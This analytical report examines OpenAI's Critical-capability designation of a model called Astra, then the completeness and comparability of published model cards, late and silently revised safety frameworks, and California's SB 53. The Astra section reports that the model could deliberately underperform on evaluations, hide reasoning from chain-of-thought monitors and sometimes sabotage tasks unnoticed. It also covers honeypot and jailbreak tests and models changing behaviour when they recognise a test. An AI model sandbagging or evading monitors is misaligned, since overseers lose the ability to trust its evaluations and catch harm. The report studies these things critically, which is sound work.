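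OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, following a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI then ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

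Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control. One route to the Critical threshold requires unaided attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Success against one browser and one operating system does not quite establish that, but it is alarming enough that OpenAI was right to choose the higher level.

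OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's precautions, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it meant to deploy and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

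A company that accepts such costs is doing more than filling in forms, but it is harder to say how much credit the reports deserve. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. However, the two-week pause began after the breach and before the finding about Astra. The breach may have persuaded people more quickly than a Capabilities Report could have.

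### A framework that Astra overtook

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Its rule for Critical cyber capability was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

OpenAI does not seem to have updated its Preparedness Framework before releasing Astra. On August 18, the company was still saying that it "will evolve" the framework. On September 1, it assessed Astra against the 2025 version's two conditions for Critical capability, with their wording unchanged. After the release, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify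 this. The nine most recent items on its news page, *Safety*, run from October 7 to November 9 and include new rules for model behaviour but no new Preparedness Framework. The page is weak evidence that OpenAI has not published one, but the dates before Astra's release are fairly clear.

It is more debatable whether OpenAI broke its halt rule. It paused some work on Astra and continued other work at a smaller scale, although from August 7 onward it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. If it had done the same with Astra, the halt rule would have taken effect nearly four weeks before the formal designation.

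OpenAI could answer that it did specify the safeguards. The stricter security controls began in August, and the September 1 statement requires safeguards for Critical models to stop malicious users from developing serious attacks and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. The 2025 rule did not oblige the company to put these requirements into a new edition of the framework.

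This answer is partly convincing, but the requirements describe what safeguards should achieve without stating how reliably, so nobody outside OpenAI can use them to check whether Astra passed. A company that writes the standard for a dangerous model after testing it already knows which standards the model could meet, and is tempted to choose one that lets it release the product. Setting the standard in 2025 would have removed that temptation.

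### What the Astra card records

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the Critical finding. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it was going ahead because Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". These safeguards include refusal training, filters, tighter limits on accounts that look risky, and monitors that can stop a task. OpenAI also limited Astra's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow.

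Some of the evidence is stronger for improvement over the earlier model than for safety. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. This calculation shows why refusals alone would be inadequate for a Critical model. It is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and the filters would stop some of them. The card also includes a more demanding test, which Astra passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

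Another test used honeypots, which are tempting targets planted to see whether a model will misbehave. Testers gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if the testers ran many tests. After 100 tests without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be about 0.3%. The result is less reassuring if training had taught Astra to avoid this particular trap.

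The most uncomfortable finding concerns OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI found that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

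A model that can hide its abilities might cause a Capabilities Report to understate them, and one that can evade monitors makes a Safeguards Report less reliable. Under the framework, staff must either find a way of testing that overcomes deliberate underperformance or assume the worst plausible result. The case for the safeguards must also hold up against any ability to undermine them that staff find in testing.

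OpenAI argues that the worrying results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It regards alignment, or training the model to behave as intended, as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that hides misbehaviour better might also receive fewer flags. The result is most convincing where the flags are based on the model's actions rather than its stated reasons.

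### Changes after publication

The card has a dated change log, to which OpenAI added six entries in September. On September 9, OpenAI explained how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable. A company that adopted Astra on September 3 because of the honeypot result would not have had that explanation.

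The same day, OpenAI rewrote its section on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how testers will grade or monitor it. The new text distinguishes this reasoning from acting on it in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI also removed a chart it considered confusing and added examples of the model's reasoning. On September 22, it corrected scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had run the evaluations with the wrong configuration. That day it also added an appendix on two more models and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests. The last entry, on September 29, covers an appendix on dots, always-on agents that use Astra.

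A log like this lets readers see that a figure has changed and ask why, but it would be more useful if it showed the old and new figures side by side. The HealthBench entry gives the reason for the correction but neither set of scores, so readers need a saved copy of the original card to tell how large the error was.

### What outsiders can infer about the debate

The public record shows that OpenAI found a severe danger, delayed some of its work and added safeguards before release. It shows much less about whether or how the decision-makers reached agreement. "We believe" could refer to every reviewer or to one executive. Neither the September 1 statement nor the card's opening safety overview mentions the Safety Advisory Group or estimates residual risk, which the group is responsible for assessing.

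Three different histories would fit these documents. The group might have recommended release without dissent. It might have rejected the first set of safeguards and approved a stronger one, which would mean the process worked well. Or leadership might have overruled the group's advice to wait. The delays in August make the second history plausible but do not rule out the others.

Under the framework's publication rules, OpenAI promises to release its reasoning for a deployment decision, the scope of its tests, and any other decisive context, but not the group's recommendation. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of the discussion private, since a full account of how Astra evades monitors would help attackers and members may speak more freely if their comments are not published. One sentence stating whether leadership followed the group's advice would reveal no technical secrets. It might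 put pressure on members to agree, but it would also make it harder for leadership to overrule them.

OpenAI published the card on the day of the launch, so even a perfectly candid one would have come too late to influence the decision. The company did give earlier notice of the danger, so governments, customers and critics knew from August 7 that a Critical model might be coming. OpenAI also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. But most people saw detailed evidence about the safeguards only once Astra was available. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that brings four outside organisations into the company to assess its models and safeguards.

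### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The argument is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. For example, if a rival's model would write tools for breaking into hospitals for anyone who asked, strict filters at OpenAI might prevent hardly any attacks while still getting in the way of the hospitals' own security staff.

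OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It may then reduce its safeguards only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival still allows large cuts in safeguards. If a careless competitor blocked 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 95%, OpenAI could fall to 30% and still meet the requirement. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would judge whether that condition was met. Several companies might each reason in turn that their own model adds little to an existing danger, until attackers have five sources of help instead of one and closing any single source achieves nothing. The framework does not specify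 whether OpenAI would restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

In its statements about Astra, OpenAI describes its safeguards becoming stricter and gives no sign that it used the allowance. But it was thinking about its competitors. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

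When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses any release, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge adjusting the level of safeguards it requires, but it doesn't have to disclose how this evidence affected an ordinary assessment. A competitor's carelessness could therefore tip a close decision towards release without OpenAI having to announce it.

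## How complete and comparable published cards are

A deployer choosing between Astra and a rival model has to compare whatever the two companies decided to publish. Several teams have measured how complete published cards are, but their results differ widely, mostly because they looked at different cards and defined completeness differently.

### What 32,111 cards contained

The largest count comes from Hugging Face, where both hobbyists and large companies share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022 had a card. That is about 43%, although the paper gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the undocumented models had few users.

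The researchers then checked which sections the cards included.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards for the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had trained a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Sections on test results and limitations were each missing from more than four in five cards. A hospital or bank needs that information to decide whether to rely on a model, whereas training details mainly help developers who want to reproduce or adapt it.

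The most popular models had much better cards, averaging 521 words against 191 overall. A count that weights every card equally therefore reflects the habits of people who upload models better than it reflects the cards a typical user would have found.

Because there were so many cards, the team classified them with software that searched for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as an environmental impact section. The software might give no credit for a limitations section if a developer listed the model's faults under "Things to watch out for", but give full credit for a single vague sentence under the right heading. A keyword search also can't establish whether a statement is true, or whether the developer put the test results in a separate paper.

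These figures may overstate how complete the cards are. The team sorted the sentences in each section by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. If the sorting was accurate, only about 4% of all cards gave results in that section. The results were usually totals for a whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

Software, rather than developers, wrote most of the environmental impact sections. In 542 of the 639, the text matched the template used by two tools that build models automatically and write part of the card. Automation is promising for recording facts that a computer can measure, such as energy use, but it can't identify whom a model's mistakes might harm.

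The paper describes Hugging Face as it was in 2022. By 2026, almost all popular models had a card, according to a count by Chae and colleagues. For these models, it is now more useful to measure what the cards contain than whether they exist.

### Two scores for the same company

*AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but often without much detail. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's inner workings.

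In 2022, even among the top 100 cards, only 47% included an evaluation section. The Atlas percentage is much higher, and some of the improvement is probably real. But the Atlas used a small, varied sample and a different method, so the two percentages don't measure a trend. The 100 cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation, so a keyword search could easily miss a section.

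The Atlas team also scored 50 models, including those of the leading companies, out of 100 points, 45 of which were for safety evaluation and critical risks. Its software searched the public web for documentation on each item, and three language models graded what it found by majority vote. The whole process cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

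The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 of 200, or 74%); hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact (124, or 62%); and child safety (116, or 58%). Each of these items was worth four points per model.

xAI fared very differently in a larger project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

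xAI scored about 80% on the Atlas and 14 on the index partly because the two projects allocate points differently. The Atlas gives nearly half its points to safety, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge. The index gives a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs, which companies seldom disclose.

Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the Atlas's automated graders. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive model card documentation. If that is right, 80% was far too high a score for xAI in 2025. The index team also used AI agents to search for information, but people reviewed everything the agents found.

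A high score on the index shows that a company disclosed a lot, not that it behaved well. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists the company's answers and the reason for each point. Five of IBM's first ten points were for stating that it had not trained on customers' data or acquired new data made by people, and for follow-up questions that therefore did not apply. IBM also got the point for disclosing what it pays for licensed data, although it said a contract prevented it from discussing one supplier.

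These rules are reasonable because buyers benefit from knowing that a company did not use their data. But they make it easier for a company with simpler data sources to score high. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that it answers questions, but it isn't evidence that its Granite models are safer than those of a company that scored 40.

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of the progress made in 2024, but they also rewrote the indicators between the two editions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company in the 2024 index submitted a report on its own practices. In 2025, the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

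Comparing each company's scores over time avoids the problem of a changing list of companies, but not that of changing questions. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by 2. The clearest evidence of companies disclosing less comes from AI21 Labs, on a question that stayed nearly the same. In 2024, it disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it did not, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

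### Why long cards are hard to compare

The leading companies' cards are too long, whereas the 191-word cards on Hugging Face are too short. In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words for Free Systems, an online publication. They report that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

The average of 30,700 words covers only the system cards, since 476,000 words across all 22 documents works out to about 21,600 each. The article does not give the number of system cards. If the total counts only the 22 documents, at most 15 can be system cards, because 16 would come to more than 490,000 words. If 14 were system cards, the other eight documents would average about 5,800 words each.

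A 30,700-word card takes about two hours to read. *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that condenses each document into something like a Pokémon card, lists Astra's system card at about 28,000 words. Astra's was the longest OpenAI system card in the September collection, but Anthropic's were the longest on average.

Two companies' model cards may contain few results that can be compared. Companies often design their own tests, and some cards focus mostly on capabilities while others focus on safety. Even when two cards include the same test, the companies may have used different subsets of the questions, given their models different tools, or set different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

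The number of attempts allowed per problem can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a test on any single attempt. With one attempt per problem, it would score about 40%. If the testers allowed five independent attempts and counted a problem as solved when any of them succeeded, it would score about 92%, since the chance of failing all five is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. A weaker model with five attempts could easily outscore a stronger one with a single attempt.

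The format of the questions can also hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models identify every correct choice, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

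Google and Anthropic also reported results from versions of this test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, so readers couldn't tell whether Gemini's score was alarming. The other two companies reported expert scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six chemical and biological tests, Gemini beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

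Tests also become less useful once the best models score close to 100%, because small differences then mean little, and companies move to harder tests. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI built its own newer version. Anthropic included ExploitBench in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in the same week as Astra's. Readers can't compare a score on the original test with Astra's score on OpenAI's version, even though both measure a model's ability to exploit software flaws.

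Safety results are also hard to compare because models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. If one model does this more often than another, the two could get the same score on a safety test but behave quite differently with customers.

### STREAM, a standard for describing dangerous tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers describe question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers in enough detail for outsiders to judge the tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, but no test has to meet all of them because some, for example, apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones.

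| Group | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | The version tested, the active safeguards, the prompts, tools and attempts |
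| Performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How well people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, any notable disagreements |

A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and zero otherwise. For example, one criterion covers how to interpret a test's scores. For half a point, the developer must state whether the scores are strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must specify which score ranges would indicate that the ability is present or absent, justify those ranges, and state whether it chose them before running the test.

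McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. They treat a model's score below 60% as strong evidence that it lacks expert laboratory skills, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has those skills, so the model then needs harder tests.

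Reports should include results under conditions other than those of the standard test. In another invented example, a model averages 47% in the standard test, but 64% with extra supporting software, more computing resources and the best of five answers. A report with only the lower figure would be accurate but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

STREAM counts only information in the report itself. A developer who uses a published test gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the test's original paper. This rule makes cards longer, but it saves readers from searching several documents for a crucial fact that may not be in any of them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all the criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences.

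Fully meeting the standard would not show that a model is safe or that the test was good. A developer could meet it by perfectly describing a badly designed test, though the description would give outside experts a chance to notice the bad design.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report contained an example that met the criterion fully or partly. The reporting on any single test met a much smaller share. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

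All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so their low scores don't mean the companies broke a promise to follow it. The scores probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting at the time, since the researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed available. Companies could fix many of the gaps by copying one another, but no report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

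### Evaluation Cards, a shared index of results

STREAM relies on developers to write better reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a tool that collects published results, puts them in a common format and marks what is missing. The tool is based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with people who produce or use test results.

The tool first determines which results belong together. Different sources may list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so software matches these names. It then places each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels: a family of tests, a collection that combines several tests, the individual test, a part of that test, and the scoring rule. For example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. A "MATH"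 score from another source might cover different questions.

The tool then answers four questions about the results:

- Is there enough information to run the test again?
- How much of the documentation for the test itself is available?
- Did the developer or someone else report the score?
- Do scores from different sources or settings disagree by more than 5%?

Users can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings by name. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, has a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. The tool doesn't grade developers or rank them by completeness.

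By June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The most common omissions were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. For 180 pairings of a model and a test that both developers and outside testers had reported, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

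These figures may overstate the gap in system cards. The tool draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and user contributions, so it could miss a setting that a company mentions deep in a long PDF. But a regulator or buyer might easily miss it too, and a setting that software can't find is not much use for comparing thousands of models.

Independent confirmation was even rarer than complete settings. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. The researchers could compare scores from different organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Relying on a single source is therefore risky, although these cases may not be typical of results that nobody has checked.

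The threshold is also crude because it does not account for chance. Suppose two organisations each draw 100 questions at random from a large pool, and the model's true score is 80%. Their results would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, even if neither made a mistake in testing. A warning from the tool is a reason to check the number of questions and the settings before suspecting anyone of cheating.

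A shared format helps only if testers use it. The researchers plan to connect the tool to platforms such as Hugging Face, and *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes joint work by the coalition behind the tool and the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments have also begun to offer voluntary guidance. The US standards agency NIST sought comments until March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises testers to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, data and procedure.

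### What developers have reason to leave out

Companies have good reason to change their tests. A fixed list of tests from 2022 would have included little on agents that can break into computer systems, and a test that every leading model passes is no longer useful for detecting danger. Campsie and colleagues accept that a company's own test is often better suited to the risk the company is worried about. Requiring every developer to run the same tests could produce results that are easy to compare but cover outdated risks.

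Some details are dangerous to publish. A sample question about modifying a virus might teach readers how to do it, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because future models may learn the answers in training. Elicitation methods may also have commercial value. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies have justifiable reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of binding themselves to a fixed score, since the science of testing is still young.

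The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, nevertheless favours substantial disclosure. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that reports on biological safety tests specify the models tested and the expertise of any human participants, though it warns against drawing undue attention to some details.

STREAM offers a workable way to handle dangerous details. The developer can black out the name of a pathogen and still show how difficult a question is. It can give the withheld material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen the material. Publishing a single sample question also reveals far less to future models than publishing the whole test would. The public still has to trust the independent body, but that is better than trusting the developer alone.

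Secrecy explains only a small part of what the cards leave out. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test had 200 questions, that the model had one attempt at each, or that experts averaged 40%. When a company replaces a test, it could keep results comparable with earlier ones by running both versions on the old and new models for one release. OpenAI did part of this when it ran its new version of ExploitBench on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Readers could see how much the newer model had improved, though they still couldn't compare it with Anthropic's.

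## Late, missing and altered documents, and what the law requires

A buyer can compare two models' cards only if both cards exist when the models become available. In spring 2025, people used Google's most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for about three weeks before the company published a card for it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched the model in late March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe three promises that the company appeared to have broken:

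- In July 2023, at the White House, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. The reports were to cover dangerous capabilities, significant limitations, fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
- In October 2023, Google committed to a G7 code of conduct under which companies publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
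- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it made similar promises and agreed to be open about its risk assessments and about any part outsiders played in them.

All three promises were voluntary. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote describe what a company should disclose but set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still kept its promises.

On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". None had appeared a week later. The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether government testers in Britain or the United States had examined the model, although Google had given earlier versions of Gemini to the UK institute.

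Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April. On April 17, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Washington think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, had called it "meager". The card lacked important safety results, such as what happened when testers tried to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Bankston thought Google either had not finished its safety testing or had a new policy of holding back results until the model reached all users.

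Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. That plan fits Bankston's second explanation better than his first. But if Google had finished the tests before launch, as its spokesperson implied, it could have published a short summary of the results in March.

### Whether a preview counts as a release

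Google called the March version a "preview" and made it available, with some limits on use, through two of its services, AI Studio and Google Labs. There is a reasonable case for waiting to publish a long report on a preview, since the model may change within weeks and the report would then be out of date.

But a preview can be as widely available as a finished product. Google was also offering the model to college students across the United States. The risk depends on how many people can use a model and what they can do with it, not on its label. If a company could put off its report by calling a model "experimental" or "preview", it could delay the report indefinitely.

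Google also said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, such as one adapted for cybersecurity, which may behave very differently from the original model.

### Other late and missing cards

OpenAI released Deep Research, its research tool, in early 2025 and published the system card weeks later. That April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

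This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o and found some risks, but judged them too low to make release unsafe. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether the same was true of GPT-4.1. A weaker model adds little danger next to a stronger one only if its safeguards are as good, and the report would have been the natural place to show this.

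xAI had no extensive card until Grok 4.6 in August 2026, as Campsie and colleagues noted, but it had published a safety framework in February 2025 and revised it four times by June 2026. It published no account of what had changed in any of the four revisions, according to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI developers alter such documents.

### Measuring unannounced changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks except three that could not be retrieved. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, comparing each old text with the new one and with anything the developer had published about the revision.

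A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

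If so, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change, it was partly announced. For example, a company might report that its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which requirements changed. If the account did not mention the change even in general terms, the change was silent.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent | Silent or only partly announced |
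|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 15% | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31% | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 24% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 41% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 11% | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 42% | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 62% | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 25% | 71% |
| All eight | 392 | 30% | 64% |

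Zhu's headline figure is 64%, but 30% is closer to the share of changes that most people would call hidden. A reader who saw the announcement would know roughly where to look for the remaining third.

The table leaves out xAI's four revisions, which came with no account of the changes to check. It also leaves out five of Anthropic's seven revisions, for which the company published redlines (copies with every edit marked). The table therefore makes Anthropic look less open than its full record does. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full and found five material changes, all marked. If the other four were equally small, including all five would lower the overall figure from 64% to about 60%.

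Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, the February 2026 rewrite. It explained at length why it was loosening some commitments but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI listed twelve changes to its framework but did not disclose that a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" had become discretionary.

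Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the company had published an account, it did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Weakening a commitment can be sensible, for instance when a test is no longer informative. Zhu does not infer that anyone hid the changes on purpose, since the people who write announcements may be more eager to describe what is new.

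These percentages are less certain than the examples. An AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of classification, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. No other person classified the changes independently. When two other Anthropic models classified a sample of 50, they disagreed with Zhu mostly about which changes were fully announced and which only partly. Their results put the combined share at 52% to 55% for that sample, compared with Zhu's 58%. The general finding still holds, but a difference of a few points between two companies means very little.

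### What happens to a card when its framework changes

A card often reports that a model is below a capability threshold defined in the company's framework, not on the card itself. If the company changes the definition, the same sentence on a later card means something else.

Google DeepMind's framework once described a threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A model that doubled the pace of progress compared with 2020–2024 would clearly have crossed the old threshold, but whether it would cross the new one depends on which years count as history and how much acceleration is substantial.

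If this threshold rises, two cards published a year apart could both correctly state that the model is below it, even if the later model has crossed the old limit. A customer who read both cards would probably conclude that the danger had stayed within the same limit.

Companies could largely prevent this by naming the framework version they used and linking to a permanent copy. A version number alone is not quite enough. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label, and two of the changes were material.

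### California's SB 53

In California, these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

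A large developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and internal governance. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

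Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took under its framework. The company can put all this in a model card or system card.

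Nothing on the list concerns accuracy for different groups of people, although reporting it was the main purpose of the original model card. The law also sets no minimum length for the summaries, so a company might cover its risk assessments in a few paragraphs.

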